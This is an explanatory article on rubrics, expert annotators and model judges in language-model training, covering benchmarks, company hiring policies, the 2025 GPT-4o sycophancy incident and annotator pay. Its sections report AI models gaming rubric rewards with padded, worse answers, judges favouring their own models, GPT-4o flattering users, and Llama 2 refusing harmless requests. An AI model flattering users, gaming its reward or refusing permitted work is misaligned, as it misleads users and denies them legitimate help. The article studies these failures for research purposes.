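where *w* is a criterion's weight and *s* is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a rubric has criteria worth +5, +3 and −4, and an answer meets the first and third. It earns 5 − 4 = 1 point out of a possible 8, for a score of 0.125.

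Many versions of the formula, including the one in *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), raise negative scores to zero. An answer with one dangerous recommendation and an answer with three can then both score zero, so training won't favour the less dangerous one.

Adding up points also lets minor strengths offset a serious omission, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out. Our potassium rubric has 15 positive points. An answer that recommends 40 mmol by mouth and nothing else scores 5 (0.33), while one that discusses the kidneys, magnesium and the diuretic but never recommends any potassium scores 10 (0.67). One remedy is to group essential criteria so that an answer earns their points only if it meets all of them.

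### How professionals write criteria

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for it and gave each a positive or negative point value.

*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) reproduces one of these rubrics in full. A woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgical unit asks what to do if there are complications. An answer earns 10 points for advising her to arrange immediate transport with the staff, and 9 for listing warning signs such as heavy bleeding. It loses 10 for recommending manoeuvres that a woman in labour can't perform on herself, which someone without clinical experience could easily overlook. Two of the criteria nearly contradict each other. An answer gains 7 points for mentioning that measures including light pressure may help a prolonged labour, but loses 10 for advising light abdominal pressure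 to stimulate contractions.

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, collected 1,100 questions and 19,356 criteria in law and finance for the data company Scale AI. They vetted their 182 professionals with résumé checks and tests. The lawyers all had law degrees, and the finance specialists had a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years of experience. To keep weights consistent, annotators placed each criterion in one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then chose a number within that level's range. A second expert edited the work. An independent expert then accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid, which is good evidence that the criteria were sensible but not that the list was complete.

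Wang, Jung and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) had experts spend far more time on each task for *ProfBench*. The 38 annotators worked in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, and had passed an expertise test. About 45% held a doctorate and 18% an MBA, and the others had related degrees and work experience. They spent 10 to 20 hours on each of the 80 tasks, without help from language models. The total was at least 800 hours, more than physicians spent on over 7,000 rubrics for *ClinAlign*. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement.

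The effort seems to have produced criteria that are easy to apply. When two more annotators rechecked some of the answers, agreement on whether they met the criteria reached a kappa of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for two experts applying the PRBench criteria and a little under 0.4 for physicians on HealthBench. Many ProfBench criteria only require an answer to state a particular point, which would also raise agreement. Criteria that are easy to apply can still be poor, and Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), who used the collection in *Rubricon*, left out its chemistry tasks because they found vague criteria and inconsistent demands for numerical precision.

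### Training models on rubrics

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI used rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. GPT-4o wrote the criteria for about 20,000 medical questions, using a reference answer for each. The Qwen model answered each question 16 times, GPT-4o-mini scored the answers against the rubric, and reinforcement learning made higher-scoring answers more likely. On HealthBench, the best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on GPT-4o-mini's overall marks from 1 to 10.

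That version didn't add up points. GPT-4o-mini read the whole rubric and then gave a single mark, which worked better than the weighted sum.

Gunjal and colleagues also compared criteria written by physicians with criteria written by a model. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others, scoring the answers against the physicians' criteria.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
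|---|---|
| Expert answers, as demonstrations | 20.4% |
| Overall marks | 23.9% |
| Overall marks from a judge that saw a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

The physicians' knowledge helped much more as criteria than as demonstrations. This is partly because the test itself consists of criteria, and even a perfect imitation of the answers that physicians wrote for HealthBench would not have scored well on it. Dhole found that those answers earned only 37% on average.

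The 1.1-point gap between the last two rows is too small to show that model-written rubrics are better. Another run with rubrics that the same model wrote from reference answers scored 37.2%, so scores can vary by more than 1.1 points between similar runs. Rubrics written without reference answers did worse, which is why Gunjal and colleagues call expert guidance crucial, but a better model made up for most of the missing expertise. When GPT-4o wrote the rubrics without reference answers, the trained model scored 34.2%, almost the same as with the physicians' own rubrics.

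Exact weights seem to matter little. Removing them raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the criteria for common mistakes left it unchanged. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Experts may therefore help more by adding criteria than by refining the weights of existing ones. However, a model supplied the common mistakes in this experiment, and physicians might have anticipated more important ones.

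Rao and Callison-Burch trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model using a smaller set of 402 prompts that tested whether a model follows complicated instructions. The prompts had an average of 7.4 expert-curated criteria each. Four fifths of the prompts were used for training and the rest for validation. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined in the last two.

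The decline could reflect unstable training or too many passes over a small dataset, so it doesn't prove that the model was gaming the criteria. A model that games a rubric would probably raise its training score while its answers got worse by other measures. Answers on the validation prompts were a third shorter at the best point than before training, so the model hadn't learned to pad them.

The gain is uncertain. Rao and Callison-Burch checked the validation score ten times and reported the highest, 0.795, up from 0.756 before training. When a different judge marked a new set of answers, the gain shrank to 0.023 and could have been due to chance. The model improved most on style, phrasing and format, but still failed some criteria about content and facts.

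### Whether experts still need to write the criteria

A model that writes criteria may favour answers like its own. *ProfBench*, by Wang and colleagues, describes an extreme case from an earlier test called DeepResearch-Bench. Gemini-2.5-Pro had generated both the criteria and the reference answers for that test, and then scored over 97% in every category.

Even with a reference answer, a model can write criteria that are not tied to expert knowledge. One question in the science data from Gunjal and colleagues asks about the solubility of boric acid and the effect of "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of emulsifiers. A chemist would probably have corrected the question before writing a rubric. The reference answer states only that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene. From this, a model wrote a rubric with 24 positive points, of which only 5 are for the fact in the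 reference answer and 4 are for explaining what immulcifiers do.

*Rubricon* is a more careful method from Handshake AI, a company that sells expert data. Tkachenko and colleagues start with answers from a strong model and a weak one, then proceed as follows:

1. A language model drafts five rubrics, and the program keeps the one that best separates the strong model's answers from the weak model's.
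2. The language model adds missing requirements. It also writes deliberately bad answers that the rubric might overlook, and turns their faults into new criteria.
3. The program removes criteria that the weak model meets clearly more often than the strong one, and criteria that an evasive answer could meet.
4. It repeats the second and third steps.

To test the result, they ranked eight models' answers to each question, once with the generated rubric and once with an expert's. The average rank correlation over four collections was 0.43, compared with 0.39 for the best alternative. A correlation of 0.43 means the two rubrics would put roughly 65% of pairs of answers in the same order, where chance would give 50%. Two experts would write different rubrics for the same question, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences of opinion.

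The method had some help from experts. It received their step-by-step reasoning for PRBench, where it reached its highest correlation, 0.52, and physicians' written answers for HealthBench. Tkachenko and colleagues also trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,204 HealthBench questions with rubrics the method generated. On 500 other questions, graded against physicians' criteria, this model scored about three points higher than one trained with rubrics from the best alternative method. They didn't train a model on the physicians' criteria for comparison. They recommend that experts always review generated rubrics, which fits their results but also benefits their employer's business.

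*RubricRAG* retrieves physicians' rubrics for similar questions and shows them to a model as examples when it writes criteria for a new question. Dhole compared the resulting criteria with those that physicians had written for the same question. With the examples, by one measure of similarity, the share of physicians' criteria that the model missed fell from 56% to 41%, and the share of its own criteria that matched none of theirs fell from 56% to 42%. An unmatched criterion isn't necessarily wrong, since the physicians could have overlooked it. The method also produced more repetitive criteria, for example rewarding an answer for advising a transfer and then penalising it for failing to.

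Dhole also scored physicians' answers to 300 questions with both kinds of rubric. The correlation between the two sets of scores rose from 0.43 to 0.55. This correlation measures how well the rubrics agree on which questions received good answers, but reinforcement learning requires that a change that raises an answer's score on the generated rubric also improves the answer by the expert's standards.

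In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) tested whether editing answers to satisfy a generated rubric also makes them meet more of the physicians' criteria. They took GPT-5.6-Terra's answers to 105 HealthBench questions and had the model edit each answer as lightly as possible until it met every criterion in the generated rubric. They then counted how many of the physicians' criteria each answer had failed before the edit and now met. The net gain was 11% with rubrics written by Anthropic's Opus-5 and indistinguishable from zero with rubrics from two other models.

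When Skalnes and colleagues edited the answers to fail every generated criterion, the answers also stopped meeting 55 to 70% of the physicians' criteria they had previously met. They conclude that generated rubrics are more useful for detecting that a model has become worse than for improving it. RubricRAG's measures didn't reveal this difference, and all three rubric writers scored moderately well on them with the same data.

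The pattern also held when the researchers changed one criterion at a time, which matters because failing every criterion can make an answer so bad that any sensible rubric would detect it. Changing an answer to meet a generated criterion it had failed left its score on the physicians' rubric unchanged in 82 to 87% of cases, compared with only 47 to 57% when the answer was changed to fail a criterion it had met.

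This seems to conflict with the training experiments, in which generated rubrics clearly raised scores on physicians' criteria. The most likely explanation is that those experiments used small models, which often leave out basic points that any rubric would include. GPT-5.6-Terra already covers most of these, and the points it still misses may be ones that another model would also leave out of a rubric. If so, physicians' criteria become more useful as models improve. This remains a guess, however, because editing an answer once may not have the same effect as training on thousands of them.

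### Higher scores and worse answers

Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward a worse answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a medical experiment that used a strong judge during training. A panel of three leading models then compared the model's answers from before and after training. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when judging without it.

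The paper attributes the reversal to qualities missing from the rubrics, such as relevance, brevity and factual precision. Experts can easily leave these out. A physician who writes a rubric for the potassium question might not think to deduct points for a 3,000-word reply that lists every possible cause and treatment. This matters less when the rubric is only used as a test, because few models would write such a reply on their own. Training on the rubric can produce one, since each extra paragraph may meet another criterion and loses no points. All the judges were models, though, so it would be worth asking physicians which answers they prefer.

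Criteria can also reward the wrong response to a bad request. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the strategy and history of every company listed on the NASDAQ. One generated rubric gives points for listing them all. A superficial reply that starts with Apple and Amazon can score well on it, while a better reply would explain that the task is too large and suggest a narrower one. Fu and colleagues had a model write criteria from five points of view, including those of a user, a subject expert and a teacher. Training on these criteria led to a score 3.4 points higher on a hard part of HealthBench than training on the best rubric written from a single point of view.

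Another remedy, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model has no fixed list to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training. Neither guarantees that the rubric includes everything an expert cares about, so a developer still needs to set the rubric aside and compare answers from before and after training.

### Mistakes by the model judge

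Judges also misapply good criteria. On ordinary answers, the better judges are about as reliable as people. Akyürek and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 agreed with experts on the PRBench criteria with a kappa of 0.61, slightly above the 0.59 between two experts. But training makes any kind of answer that the judge wrongly accepts more common, even if it was rare at first. *Rubric Dropout* tracks this by measuring the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but a stronger judge marks as unmet.

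Some judging mistakes would make particular criteria almost useless. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini-3-Flash as a judge on 100 artificial conversations with known labels. It was right about factual accuracy 87% of the time, but recognised only 14% of the answers that were too long. If an expert's rubric penalised long-winded answers, a judge like this would seldom apply the penalty.

Judges can also favour certain models. In *ProfBench*, Wang and colleagues measured how much each judge overrated three models' answers relative to human marks. Letting a judge reason for longer generally brought its marks closer to the human ones, but also tended to increase its favouritism, especially towards OpenAI's o3. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI reports that models preferred their own output to better human work.

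Specific criteria, such as whether an answer recommends a magnesium check, leave less room for such preferences than general ones, such as whether it is clear and well reasoned. Gunjal and colleagues gave judge models of various sizes pairs of health answers, one approved by a practitioner and the other deliberately altered. Every judge picked the approved answer more often when it had a rubric, and the smallest judges improved the most.

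## What developers report about their own models

Most of the experiments described so far used small models, and researchers deliberately added many of the errors. AI companies hire annotators and use their work to tune very large models. Some have published what they asked annotators to do and how the models then behaved.

### Three hiring policies

Three papers from 2022 and 2023 describe hiring in enough detail to compare. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues chose the contractors for InstructGPT, a family of tuned GPT-3 models, partly by how often they agreed with the researchers' judgements. Coyne notes that 75% agreement was a soft cut-off. The researchers then gave the contractors detailed instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

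Anthropic left much more to its annotators. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, told crowdworkers to pick the more helpful and honest of two answers and mostly let them decide what those terms meant. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, so they checked the workers' writing and not their labels. They read the conversations of the roughly 20 workers who had produced about 80% of the data, rather than testing everyone.

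Meta's policy was closer to OpenAI's. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat model of that name, describes four tests for applicants. The first covered grammar, reading and writing. In the second, applicants had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers, and in the third they had to match its staff's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions. In the last, they wrote answers to at least six prompts, and the researchers marked these answers by hand. Content managers reviewed the finished work and corrected or rejected anything that broke the guidelines.

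| | OpenAI, 2022 | Anthropic, 2022 | Meta, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How annotators qualified | Agreement with researchers, handling of sensitive material | Quality and variety of their writing | Four tests of writing and agreement with staff |
| Who decided what a good answer was | Researchers, through instructions | Mostly the crowdworkers | Researchers, through guidelines |
| Priority when helping might do harm | Helpfulness, during training | Separate labels for each | Harmlessness |
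| Unwanted habit in the model | Hedging on simple questions | Recommending therapy at any sign of displeasure | Refusing harmless requests |

### Noisy labels and a useful reward model

Anthropic's labels were noisy. Its researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only 63% of about 320 comparisons, a kappa of about 0.26 if chance agreement is 50%. Yet the largest reward model trained on the workers' labels matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the workers did. On a separate set of comparisons designed to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it picked the better answer 86% of the time, compared with an average of 75% for people tested by another laboratory.

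The theory of random error predicts this result for a reward model trained on about 140,000 labels. The sample is so small that the advantage over the crowdworkers could be due to chance, but the reward model clearly learned something useful from labels that looked poor by the usual measure.

Errors that the workers shared were harder to remove. Bai and colleagues did not expect crowdworkers to check facts, and the workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. The reward model's worst mistakes were similar. In one test about American presidential elections, it strongly preferred a polished answer with the wrong number of electors to an honest admission of not knowing how the elections work. A person had written both answers, but the reward model had been trained only on machine-written ones, which may also have contributed to the mistake.

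Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the untuned GPT-3 85% of the time. On tasks that supplied all the necessary information, such as summarising a text, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues didn't train a model on labels from unscreened people, so these results don't show how much OpenAI's screening of annotators helped. Unscreened annotators preferred InstructGPT about as strongly as the screened ones did. The researchers also trained reward models on the labels of four fifths of the contractors. These models predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the contractors whose labels they had learned from. Most of what the reward models learned therefore applied to the whole group, although everyone in it had followed the same instructions.

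The companies' headline results can't be used to rank the three policies, because each company tuned a different model and had its own annotators judge it. Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred its assistant's answers to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, but the assistant had been trained to please similar crowdworkers. Bai and colleagues, who reported this figure, advise caution about it.

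In a better-controlled test in the same paper, Bai and colleagues varied which answers people compared. They trained one assistant on about 44,000 comparisons of answers from an early model, and another on the same number of comparisons, two thirds of which involved answers from improved models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant. Comparing better answers probably taught the reward model finer distinctions. However, the researchers suspect that their crowdworkers also got better during the project, and the second dataset contained more of the later labels.

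### Fewer examples of the right kind

Meta reports that its model improved notably when it set aside millions of demonstrations from outside datasets and used fewer, better ones from its own suppliers. It stopped collecting them at 27,540. *Llama 2* presents this as a lesson about quality, like that of the LIMA experiment. But the paper also says the outside data lacked variety and was poorly suited to conversation, so the new demonstrations were a better fit for a chatbot as well as better written.

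OpenAI had made a similar comparison a year earlier. Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on two public collections, using about a million examples from each, and compared the resulting models with a copy tuned on roughly 13,000 prompts with answers from their contractors. Annotators preferred the contractor-tuned copy's answers at least 70% of the time. The researchers' explanation was that the public collections consisted largely of tasks with easily marked answers, such as classification, while about 57% of customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming. The test prompts also came from those customers, which gave the contractors' data an advantage.

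Meta trained its reward models on more than 1.4 million of its own comparisons mixed with public ones. The researchers saw no sign that the public comparisons made the models worse, so Meta kept them. Public data may have been good enough for preference labels but not for demonstrations, because instruction tuning teaches a model to copy bad answers along with good ones.

*Llama 2* reports that even Meta's skilled annotators wrote answers of varying quality. The researchers examined 180 examples and found, to their surprise, that the tuned model's answers were often as good as the annotators'. They therefore moved most of the annotation effort from writing answers to comparing them. As training on preferences progressed, the model's worst answers gradually disappeared.

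Comparing answers also has limits. Meta's helpfulness reward model picked the same answer as annotators 80.7% of the time when they had marked one as significantly more helpful, but only 54.7% of the time, little better than guessing, when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure.

### Habits that began with the instructions

The unwanted habits in the table came mostly from annotators following their instructions. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they had told annotators to reward humility about what can be known, so the annotators favoured hedged answers and the reward model learned the same preference.

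InstructGPT's developers attribute a different mistake to poor coverage in its training data. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories. The data contained few questions with false premises, so the model had little chance to learn to challenge them.

Anthropic's early models suggested therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure, a problem that came from how the company collected data on harm. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and then chose the more harmful of two answers, which let them explore its weaknesses thoroughly. Training reversed these labels, so the reward model learned a great deal about what to avoid. But the data contained few examples of an excellent reply to someone with a harmful request, such as one that explains the danger and tries to talk the person out of it, and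 a stock response was enough for a high score.

Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by using more prompts that called for helpfulness. They also wanted workers to choose the best response in future, but that task needed careful wording. In an early version, workers had to provoke harmful answers while picking the least harmful one, which confused them and often led to mistakes. Later in 2022, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* kept human labels for helpfulness but had a language model judge harmlessness using written principles.

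OpenAI and Meta gave their annotators opposite priorities. OpenAI's annotators put helpfulness first during training, and InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3. Meta's annotators put harmlessness first when writing demonstrations, and Llama 2 sometimes refused innocent requests. It confused a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, with one involving an illegal drug, and it wouldn't help a party host make a "bomb drink".

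The contrast alone is weak evidence, since the models differed in many other ways. Meta also varied the share of safety examples in its training data. As the share rose, wrongful refusals increased from 15% to 27% on a set of harmless prompts chosen for their alarming words, but never exceeded 0.05% on ordinary requests. This is good evidence that the mix of data caused the wrongful refusals and that better annotators would not have prevented them. The explanations for InstructGPT's hedging and the Anthropic model's talk of therapy are plausible, but they rest on the developers' own diagnosis.

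### Forty answers from clinicians

Google's Med-PaLM is an early example of tuning on answers from medical experts. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, started from Flan-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that had already had general instruction tuning. Five clinicians with specialist experience in fields such as surgery and paediatrics wrote example answers to questions from the public. They discarded any question they couldn't write an ideal answer to, which left 40. The researchers used these questions and answers to train a short prefix that steers the model without changing its parameters.

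Nine other clinicians then judged answers to 140 new questions without knowing whether a model or a clinician had written them.

| Clinicians' judgement | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the scientific consensus | 61.9% | about 93% | 92.9% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.8% | 6.5% |
| Contains inappropriate or incorrect content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |

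The number of potentially harmful answers fell from about 42 to about 8, which is too large a drop to be chance, and Med-PaLM matched the clinicians on that measure. But it made no progress on incorrect content, which still appeared in nearly one answer in five. The apparent rise of 2.6 points amounts to only three or four answers, each judged by a single clinician, so it may not be real.

A likely explanation is that Med-PaLM learned to leave less out, since the share of answers lacking important information fell from 47.2% to 15.1%. An answer about ear pain becomes much safer if it tells the reader when to see a doctor, even if another sentence is wrong. Forty examples can teach a model to include such warnings, but they contain very little medical knowledge. This fits the evidence from LIMA that a small set of demonstrations mainly changes how a model answers.

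Singhal and colleagues didn't test 40 answers written by careful people without medical training, so we don't know how much of the improvement required clinicians. When choosing questions, clinicians sometimes discarded one because nobody knew the answer. Schulman's argument about tuning suggests that those questions were worth keeping, since a good reply would have shown the model how to express uncertainty.

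### More than 170 clinicians at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work on conversations that show signs of psychosis or mania, conversations about suicide or self-harm, and conversations in which a user seems to depend emotionally on the chatbot. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors took part, from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who had practised in 60 countries. Each did one or more of the following: writing ideal responses, analysing the model's responses, rating their safety, and giving general advice.

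OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in these conversations, and had outside experts review them. It used the guides to train and evaluate the model. In one published example, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The updated model responds gently that no aircraft can do this, offers exercises to reduce panic, and suggests talking to a friend, a doctor or a crisis line.

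To test the update, psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 responses from the new GPT-5 and older models. Automated graders separately checked how often the new and previous versions of GPT-5 followed the guides.

| Topic | Clinicians: fall in undesired responses since GPT-4o | Automated graders: compliance before and after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 39% | 27% → 92% |
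| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The automated results show larger improvements than the clinicians' ratings. On psychosis and mania, for example, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. The two columns needn't match, because they compare the new model with different predecessors. But the automated test also measures compliance with the guides OpenAI had used in training, so part of the gain shows only that the model learned those guides. The clinicians' ratings are a better test of whether it learned good care, although the clinicians came from the network that had helped with the work.

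Random disagreement among the clinicians may have made the improvement look smaller than it was. They agreed on whether a response was desirable 71 to 77% of the time. Agreement would be about 75% if each of them independently misjudged 15% of the responses. At that error rate, if the true rate of bad responses fell from 40% to 10% (a 75% reduction), the clinicians would record a fall from 43% to 22% (a 49% reduction).

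That calculation assumes that every response has a correct rating. If the clinicians disagreed about what good care is, as the three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues did, there is no true rate to estimate. The agreement figures, which correspond to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 at most, still show that asking a simpler question doesn't remove disagreement.

OpenAI also estimates that undesired responses in real conversations fell by 65 to 80%. These conversations are rare and hard to detect. About 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and the company warns that small changes in measurement can greatly change such figures. Around the same time, it also introduced reminders to take breaks, wider access to crisis lines, and a system that sends sensitive conversations to safer models. The clinicians' work very probably helped, since they rated the new model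 higher, but no published evidence separates the effect of the ideal responses they wrote from that of the guides or other training.

### The flattery incident

A few months earlier, in late April 2025, OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o despite doubts from its own testers. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions, and the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

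Those users were in effect unpaid annotators, with no guidelines or screening. If most of them liked being flattered, as earlier studies suggest, collecting more ratings wouldn't have helped. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

This can happen even if nobody changes the main reward. In a made-up example, the main reward deducts 1 point for flattery and the users' ratings add 1.5. If the main reward counts for 80% of the total and the ratings for 20%, flattery loses half a point (−0.8 + 0.3). If each counts for half, flattery gains a quarter of a point (−0.5 + 0.75), and training makes it more common. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

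Before releasing a new version of a model, OpenAI asks experienced staff who know its published rules for model behaviour well to talk to it. Their expertise is in how the company wants its models to behave rather than in medicine or psychology. Some felt that this version was slightly off, but none explicitly identified flattery, and some were more worried about its tone and style. The automated tests looked good, and a small group of users in a trial seemed to like the model. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI released the model based on the favourable results and later called this the wrong decision.

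The company now says it will block a release over qualitative doubts even when the numbers look good. That seems sensible, but one incident can't show how often such doubts are right. Testers may have had similar doubts about earlier updates that turned out to be fine.

It is also uncertain how far thumbs-up ratings caused the flattery. OpenAI says that several changes, including ones to the model's memory and to how recent its data was, may have contributed in combination. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the incident quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who said that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI first changed this message, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. It says the change reduced much of the harm before it fully restored the old model. This shows that instructions could restrain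 the flattery, but does not establish that they had caused it.

### Where "delve" might come from

Chatbots also have milder habits that readers have learned to recognise, such as overusing the word "delve". *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether annotators might be responsible. It first identified words that models trained on human feedback use considerably more often than models without that training. When asked to choose between texts, people preferred those containing more of these words.

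The preference needn't be strong to have a large effect. Suppose that annotators choose the version with "delve" 55% of the time when two answers are otherwise alike. The gap between the reward model's scores would be ln(55/45), or about 0.20. In the standard theory of RLHF, training that runs to its optimum multiplies the odds of one answer over another by

$$e^{\,\text{gap}/\beta}$$

where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a β of 0.1, the odds of the "delve" version increase more than sevenfold. A smaller β allows an even larger change, and Bai and colleagues used 0.001, though training in practice stops well short of the optimum. An annotator could look through her own labels and never notice the preference that produced the habit.

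It isn't clear why people prefer these words. The raters' background could explain it. If they are mostly young, for instance, models may be spreading a younger generation's vocabulary, which would be ordinary language change happening unusually fast. Or the task could explain it, because raters who have to choose quickly between two texts may take a formal word as a sign of care, even if they would never use it themselves. Comparing the words raters reward with the words they use in their own writing would help separate these explanations.

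An earlier paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), compared versions of Meta's Llama and concluded that RLHF might contribute to the overuse of certain words. This idea is hard to test from outside the companies. They publish little about their annotators, so the researchers recruited 201 people in India as a substitute, although InstructGPT's contractors lived mostly in the United States and Southeast Asia. The participants read short scientific abstracts written by a model that was instructed either to include four of 21 overused words or to avoid those words and 21 others. These instructions could have changed the writing in other ways, and readers might have responded to those changes instead.

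### What companies disclose

The InstructGPT and Llama 2 papers are unusually informative about how the companies tested applicants, what they told annotators to prioritise, and how many examples they used. OpenAI's 2025 post on sensitive conversations gives the number of clinicians and how often they agreed, but not how many ideal responses they wrote or how training used them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), part of the model's safety documentation, repeats the figure of more than 170 experts and the 65 to 80% improvement, and dates the update to 3 October. Neither document shows which part of the clinicians' work contributed to the improvement.

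It has also become harder to tell which data people wrote. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a small set of demonstrations that Meta used to improve its image-reading model. Either people or Meta's best models had rewritten and checked every example. Human judges clearly preferred the resulting model, but the paper doesn't separate the people's contribution from the models'. OpenAI likewise says it tunes ChatGPT on ideal responses written by humans or by existing models. It also says it tests many small changes separately before combining them, but the flattery incident shows that changes that look good separately can cause problems when combined.

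Companies sometimes publish a conclusion without the evidence behind it. *Llama 2* reports that data from different suppliers led to markedly different models. This may be the paper's most useful finding for anyone choosing a supplier, but the paper doesn't name the suppliers, give the size of the differences, or explain what the better suppliers did.

Companies also choose which results to publish. OpenAI explained the flattery incident in detail after hundreds of millions of people had access to the model and many had noticed the problem. A company that paid specialists for a year and saw no improvement would not face such pressure, and its suppliers would have good reason to want it to stay quiet.

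## Accounts from the people who do the work

AI companies rarely name the suppliers of their human data. Most of what outsiders know about those suppliers comes from interviews with annotators, from lawsuits and from the suppliers' own announcements.

### Who buys and who sells

Large AI developers buy much of their expert data from vendors, which recruit professionals and pay them as independent contractors. Mercor started in 2023 as a hiring platform for engineers. Handshake, a job site for students and graduates, has moved into AI training. Scale AI became known for labelling data for self-driving cars, and Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025. Their competitors include Surge AI, Micro1, Invisible Technologies and Snorkel AI.

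Vendors also buy from each other. *Feeding the machine* (2025), an article in The Verge, reports that Scale AI asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers in early 2024. Annotators often sign up with several vendors. Matt Fitzpatrick, who runs Invisible, says in Fast Company Middle East's *How human expertise is quietly powering AI* (late 2025) that AI companies often order data from several vendors and compare the results. If some of the same people did the work for two vendors, differences between the results may reflect how the vendors managed the work more than whom they recruited.

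The business grew quickly in 2026. Mercor raised $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion, its chief executive announced (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Foody put the company's gross annualised revenue at $3 billion, twelve times its latest monthly sales of $250 million, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. Two people who know Handshake's finances told The Information that its equivalent figure for AI training was nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January (*Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*). Snorkel's chief executive claimed more than $350 million in September.

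Gross revenue includes the money that vendors pass on to annotators. Handshake pays out 60 to 70% of it, which leaves about $300 million, according to Huxiu's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview with Handshake's chief executive. Mercor said on its website in November that it pays out more than $4 million a day. That is about $1.5 billion a year, or half its gross revenue. The real share may be higher, because the website had already given the same daily figure in September.

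### What annotators earn

Headlines about pay tend to quote the highest advertised rates. The figure in the title of PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) comes from adverts for civil rights attorneys. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarises a Bloomberg article from November 2025, mentions Surge offers of up to $1,000 an hour for start-up chief executives and venture capitalists. Company figures in the Swedish business publication Dagens PS and elsewhere show that average pay is much lower.

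| Whose pay | Dollars an hour | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor, average | over 85 | Late 2025 | Company figure in Fast Company Middle East |
| Mercor, average | 111 (website) or about 125 (Foody) | September 2026 | Company figures in Dagens PS |
| Mercor, average contracted rate | 90 | November 2026 | Mercor |
| All AI trainers, average | 31 | September 2026 | Mercor's summary of job sites, in Dagens PS |
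| Doctors at Mercor, advertised range | 110–250 | September 2026 | Dagens PS |
| Lawyers at Mercor, advertised range | 60–150 | September 2026 | Dagens PS |
| Civil rights attorneys, advertised | 400 | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Surge, top offer | 1,000 | November 2025 | Slashdot |

Mercor's averages probably measure different things, such as agreed rates and actual payments, so they don't show whether pay is rising or falling.

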